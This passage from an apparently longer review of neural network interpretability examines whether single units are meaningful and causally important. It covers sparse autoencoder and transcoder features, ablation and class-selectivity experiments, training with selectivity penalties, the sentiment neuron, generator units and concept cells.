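A feature that is easy to describe may not be one the original network uses. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and the part they miss is hard to interpret. They may also split one feature into several narrower ones, or assign one feature's cases to another. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 test in which sparse autoencoders did no better than an ordinary probe across 113 classification tasks. They also cite a study which found that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn mostly different features.

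Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem in transcoders. They trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. That is slightly more than the layer's 20,480 units, counting positive and negative activations separately, so making the transcoder far larger added surprisingly few reliable features.

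Many of the reliable features were copies of units. The researchers compared each feature's weights with those of every unit and called it a "neuron feature" if both its incoming and outgoing weights closely matched those of a single unit. Across 13 transcoders for models from three families, neuron features made up roughly half of the active features in late layers. They also accounted for most of the similarity between how the transcoder and the original layer reacted to small changes in the input.

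This result does not show that the matched units each have one meaning, because a transcoder has to imitate a layer made of units, and copying some of them is an obvious way to do that. In one layer, the matching features were active only about a third as often as their units, so they may leave out some of those units' unrelated responses. In the transcoder with a million features, just over half of the features that recurred did not match any unit, which suggests that some of what transcoders learn is real and spread across units.

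### Are single units good enough after all?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on studying individual units too early. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice, kept the units with the largest contributions, and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 units were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which is similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed.

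Earlier comparisons made units look worse partly because they used the layer's output, which mixes the activations of many units. Using the units' own activations made the groups about 100 times smaller, and a better way to estimate each unit's contribution removed the remaining difference.

However, a small group of units can control a behaviour even if each one is polysemantic. The test used simple sentences built from a few templates, so it did not show what else the 200 units respond to. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested polysemanticity more directly by checking how easily an automated judge could distinguish the examples that activated one unit or feature from those that activated others. The judge did about as well with units as with transcoder features when the examples were those that produced the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with units when the examples came from the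 whole range. As with top images, looking only at the strongest responses can miss a unit's other meanings.

*NeuronScope* also found that separate descriptions of a unit's meanings predict its activations better than a single description does. However, some units that appear to respond to unrelated things may follow a simple rule that nobody has noticed. For example, a unit that is active for 3, 13 and 23 looks polysemantic to someone who hasn't noticed that all three numbers end in 3. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe work by Feucht and colleagues that traced addition in a Llama model to 28 units in one layer, whose responses to numbers repeat at regular intervals.

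The best choice may depend on the layer and the model. Neuron features were rare in early layers, perhaps because units there are more polysemantic. The number of units matters too. In a version of Gemma 4 that divides its units into many groups and uses only some groups for each piece of text, single units matched two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases, far more often than in the other models tested. Superposition would predict this, since fewer features have to share a unit when a network has more units. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes polysemanticity as a pervasive problem in the most advanced models.

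### Training networks with cleaner units

Researchers can also try to prevent polysemantic units instead of untangling them afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a 2022 attempt that changed the activation function in a language model's units. More units then had a single clear meaning, but the others became harder to interpret, as if the remaining features had moved into fewer units.

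In another approach, mentioned by Arora and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to have sparse circuits from the start. If training forces most of a network's weights to zero, each unit can receive signals from only a few others, so it has fewer ways to combine unrelated things. But the network probably also represents fewer features with the same number of units. In Elhage's small networks, this loss is small when features are common and large when they are rare, and much of what a language model has to represent, such as the names of particular people, comes up very rarely.

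## Does a selective unit matter to what the network does?

Cleaner units make a network easier to understand only if the network uses them. A unit can respond perfectly to dogs without helping the network to recognise one. Suppose a network has three units that each have an activation of 10 for every dog and 0 for everything else. The next layer calculates a dog score,

$s = 0 \cdot a_1 + 0.5\,a_2 + 0.5\,a_3$

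and the network answers "dog" if the score is above 3. All three units are perfectly selective by any of the usual measures. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes their activations.

| Picture | Change | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | none | 10 | dog |
| Dog | silence Unit 1 | 10 | dog |
| Dog | silence Unit 2 | 5 | dog |
| Dog | silence Units 2 and 3 | 0 | not a dog |
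| Car | none | 0 | not a dog |
| Car | set Unit 1 to 10 | 0 | not a dog |
| Car | set Unit 2 to 10 | 5 | dog |

Unit 1 never affects the network's answer because its weight is zero. Silencing Unit 2 also has no effect, because Unit 3 acts as a backup, but turning Unit 2 on is enough to change the answer for a car.

Ablation, which silences a unit, tests whether a trained network needs that unit, but it can miss a unit's role if other units can do the same job. Setting a unit to a chosen value tests whether the rest of the network responds to it, though that value might never occur with that input. Neither method can show whether the network had to develop selective units. To test that, researchers train new networks with a reward or a penalty for selectivity. This changes all the units at once, so it can't show what any particular unit does.

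### Ablation and class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They silenced a unit by fixing its activation at zero. In a test on the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. The measured importance of a unit therefore depends partly on the value that replaces its activation.

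The team compared each unit's class selectivity index with the increase in the network's error after ablation. In the digit network, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others. Using mutual information instead of the index gave similar results.

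The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Differences between layers may also have contributed to the overall correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while ablation did more damage in early layers.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which depend heavily on individual units tend to do worse on new images. When they shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, its accuracy fell faster as they silenced more units. Among 200 networks trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which lowers class selectivity, also made networks more resistant to ablation. The team suggested that highly class-selective units might even be harmful, but batch normalisation changes many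 other things about a network, so this evidence is not conclusive.

### When an average hides a specific loss

A network can lose much of its ability to recognise one class without much change in its overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and one of its units responded to beds. Silencing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

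An average loss of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, but that loss alone would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, silencing that unit alone lowered the network's accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since the researchers took the largest of 365 changes for each unit and had only 200 test images per class. But when they silenced random mixtures of units and took the largest drop in the same way, the drops were smaller. This is good evidence that single units carry information the network uses to recognize particular classes.

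The more class-selective a unit was, the more its ablation tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class, although it tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Zhou and colleagues then used the selectivity of units in three networks to learn to predict which class would lose the most accuracy, and tested the predictions on two other networks. The predictions were right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses.

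The two studies mostly answer different questions. Average accuracy falls equally whether removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in one class or by 2 points in each of ten classes, so it is a fair measure of the unit's overall importance but can hide its specific role. Averaging hides much less when there are only ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, where a 23-point loss in one class would by itself lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points. The weak results for digits and CIFAR-10 therefore probably have another explanation as well, such as backup units or gains in other classes.

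Silencing several units at once reduces the chance that other units will compensate for the loss. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made hardly any difference.

Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment with VGG-16. They tested how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, weighting the two groups equally so that guessing would score 50%. For ski resorts it scored 81.4%. The four units that mattered most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and silencing them lowered the score to 64.0%. Silencing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 units and silenced the other 492 in the layer, the score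 for ski resorts was still 77.7%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of silencing on different ones, so a lucky ranking does not explain the result.

They found the same pattern across the 365 classes. Silencing a class's top 20 units left an average score of 53.0%. There are only 512 units, so the average unit must be in the top 20 for about 14 classes. The units that best matched a concept also tended to be important to more classes than other units. A snow unit could help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Because it responds to all three, its class selectivity would be lower than if it responded only to ski resorts. A unit with a low class selectivity index can therefore still clearly prefer one kind of thing and play an important role. Morcos and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to this kind of selectivity, which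 they did not measure.

Other ablation results are mixed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, scored how independent each unit is of the others in its layer and concluded that interpretable units are not critical to a network's accuracy on new images. But Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies in which selective units mattered more than less selective ones. Ukita (2018) found this for units that preferred edges at a particular angle, and Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found it for units selective for linguistic features in language models.

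### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation cannot settle the matter, because a network that developed with a unit in place may depend on it even if it could have learned to do without. They therefore controlled selectivity during training. Training an image classifier normally minimises a quantity called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They added a term for selectivity:

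$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$

Here $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The selectivity term $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. The researchers left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to give an answer.

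For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the first term is 0.69. With $\alpha = -1$ and an average selectivity of 0.35, the second term adds 0.35. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 would cut the second term by 0.13, so the total loss would fall as long as the probability of the correct class stayed above about 0.44.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures of 200 kinds of object, and trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting, each from a different random starting point. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

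| Network | Average class selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16-like network | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16-like network | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

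Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested lowered it significantly, and a much larger one reduced it to about 25%. The networks therefore needed much less class selectivity than they normally develop, and performed worse with much more.

A network might avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To check this, the researchers searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where class information is most directly useful for the answer. The experiment shows that networks can work without much class selectivity in individual units, although combinations of units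 near the output apparently keep theirs.

The harm from rewarding selectivity doesn't seem to come only from units falling silent for nearly all images, which would raise their index but make the network do badly. Most units were still active for at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped. Damage to the early layers, whose units detect edges and textures that many classes share, can't be the whole explanation either, because the researchers found similar results when they applied the reward only to the first three layers or only to the last three.

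The evidence that lowering selectivity helps is weaker, because accuracy improved in only one of the three networks, ResNet18. Extra terms in the loss often improve accuracy by discouraging memorisation, so the gain may have little to do with selectivity.

### Corrupted and adversarial images

In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether selectivity affects how well networks cope with altered pictures. They used the same training method with ResNet18, ResNet20 and the larger ResNet50.

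Less selective networks did better on pictures with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise. ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures rose from 13.5% to 17% with a fairly strong penalty on selectivity, and it improved for all 15 types of corruption. The benefit was less consistent in ResNet20, which improved for 14 of 19 types.

The result was the opposite for adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes calculated from the network's own weights to make it fail. As the changes became larger, networks whose units were more selective kept more of their accuracy. In these networks, a unit's sensitivity to small changes varied more across images and across units. Leavitt and Morcos think this makes it harder to find a change that affects many units at once.

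The relationship also held in reverse. Training ResNet18 on adversarial images raised its class selectivity, and training it with a method that improves performance on corrupted images lowered it. The researchers found no effect on unaltered photographs that others had collected because networks tend to misclassify them.

All of these networks were image classifiers, and Leavitt and Morcos warn in both papers that the results may not apply to other tasks. Class selectivity is only one kind of selectivity, but reducing it far enough would remove some other kinds too. For example, a unit that was equally active for CIFAR-10's six kinds of animal and silent for its four kinds of vehicle would have an index of 0.29. Such units must have been rare when ResNet20's average index was about 0.01, 20 times lower than normal. Units that respond to features equally common in every class, such as an edge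 at a certain angle, could have survived.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known examples of a single unit that seems to matter comes from a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training did not use labels for which reviews were positive, but one unit had a high value after positive text and a low value after negative text. Applying a threshold to this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

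Radford and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But the other 4,095 units might hold much of the same information. To find out, a researcher would have to train a classifier on those units alone.

They also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 for every character while the network generated new reviews, and the reviews became positive or negative to match. This is better evidence than the classification result because it shows that the rest of the network responds to the unit. However, they published only a handful of samples and no success rate. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise. The researchers thought this might be because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data.

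In 2019, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed the sentiment unit instead, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on the network's performance as equivocal. The two results are compatible because changing a unit can change the output even if the network can perform the task without that unit, as with Unit 2 in the first table.

### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

Bau and colleagues found similar effects in networks that generate images. These networks turn a list of random numbers into an image that resembles the ones they were trained on. Their units act before the image exists, so a unit that is active where a tree will appear may help to draw the tree, but it is not detecting one.

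In a generator of outdoor church scenes, silencing 20 units associated with trees reduced the area covered by trees by more than half. Other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, and could produce a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree.

The units therefore have a fairly specific effect, but other parts of the network also affect what it draws. Some trees remained after the team silenced all 20 units, and later layers helped determine whether a door appeared and what it looked like. In another generator, trained on kitchens, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network also drew some windows while this unit was inactive.

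### Personality concepts in language models

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, tested whether units selective for a psychological concept also affect a language model's answers. They used 60 short statements from a questionnaire that measures five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. The model, mainly Llama 3 8B, had to name the trait each statement describes.

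For each trait, the researchers ranked the units by average precision and selected the top 30%. To push the model from the correct trait towards another, they set the units for the new trait to unusually high values and the units for the correct trait to unusually low ones. They then measured the effect on the model's own answer and on the output of a probe they had trained to read the trait from one layer.

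For some traits, the probe's output switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of trials. The model's answer switched much less often, in at most about half of trials, and the rate varied widely between traits. Extraversion was the easiest to produce. When the researchers aimed for agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "extraversion" instead. Changing units in only one layer had almost no effect on the answer.

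The strong effect on the probe is not very surprising, because the researchers changed units that feed directly into the activations the probe reads. The model's answer depends on many more calculations, which can dilute or override the change. The answer is also the better test of whether the units matter, and the evidence from it is modest. Changing 30% of the units is a very large intervention, and Harada and Hamada report no comparison with an equally large group of random units. With only 12 statements per trait, many of the selected units may also have responded to the wording of particular statements.

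The experiment tested the model's ability to recognise descriptions of a trait. The model's only output was a single label, so the experiment did not test whether the units change what the model writes in ordinary text. A unit that helps a model classify a statement as describing extraversion does not necessarily make the model write like an extravert.

### Controlling a display with concept cells

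In the 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues, patients used their own MTL neurons to bring one of two overlaid pictures into view. The neurons affected the display only because the researchers had programmed a computer to connect the two, so the result does not show that the neurons cause thoughts about the people in the pictures.

The experiment shows that the cells' firing contains enough information for a computer to tell which of the two pictures a patient is trying to see, and that patients can influence that firing by thinking. The display could also have helped them, because as the target became clearer, seeing it would also have increased the neuron's firing.

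All of this could have happened even if the patient's brain did not use the recorded cells. The computer could have read a cell just as well if the cell merely reflected a thought that other neurons had produced. The researchers did not silence a cell or make it fire, which are the interventions that reveal a unit's role in a trained network.

One cell is also very unlikely to be necessary, because millions of MTL neurons probably respond to Jennifer Aniston, and any of the more responsive ones could have controlled the display. If the cell on the microwire had died, the patient would have lost control of the picture but could presumably still have thought about her. To test whether the neurons that respond to Aniston are necessary for thinking about her, researchers would have to silence a large share of them, as Lettvin's fictional surgeon did with the mother cells, while sparing their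 neighbours.
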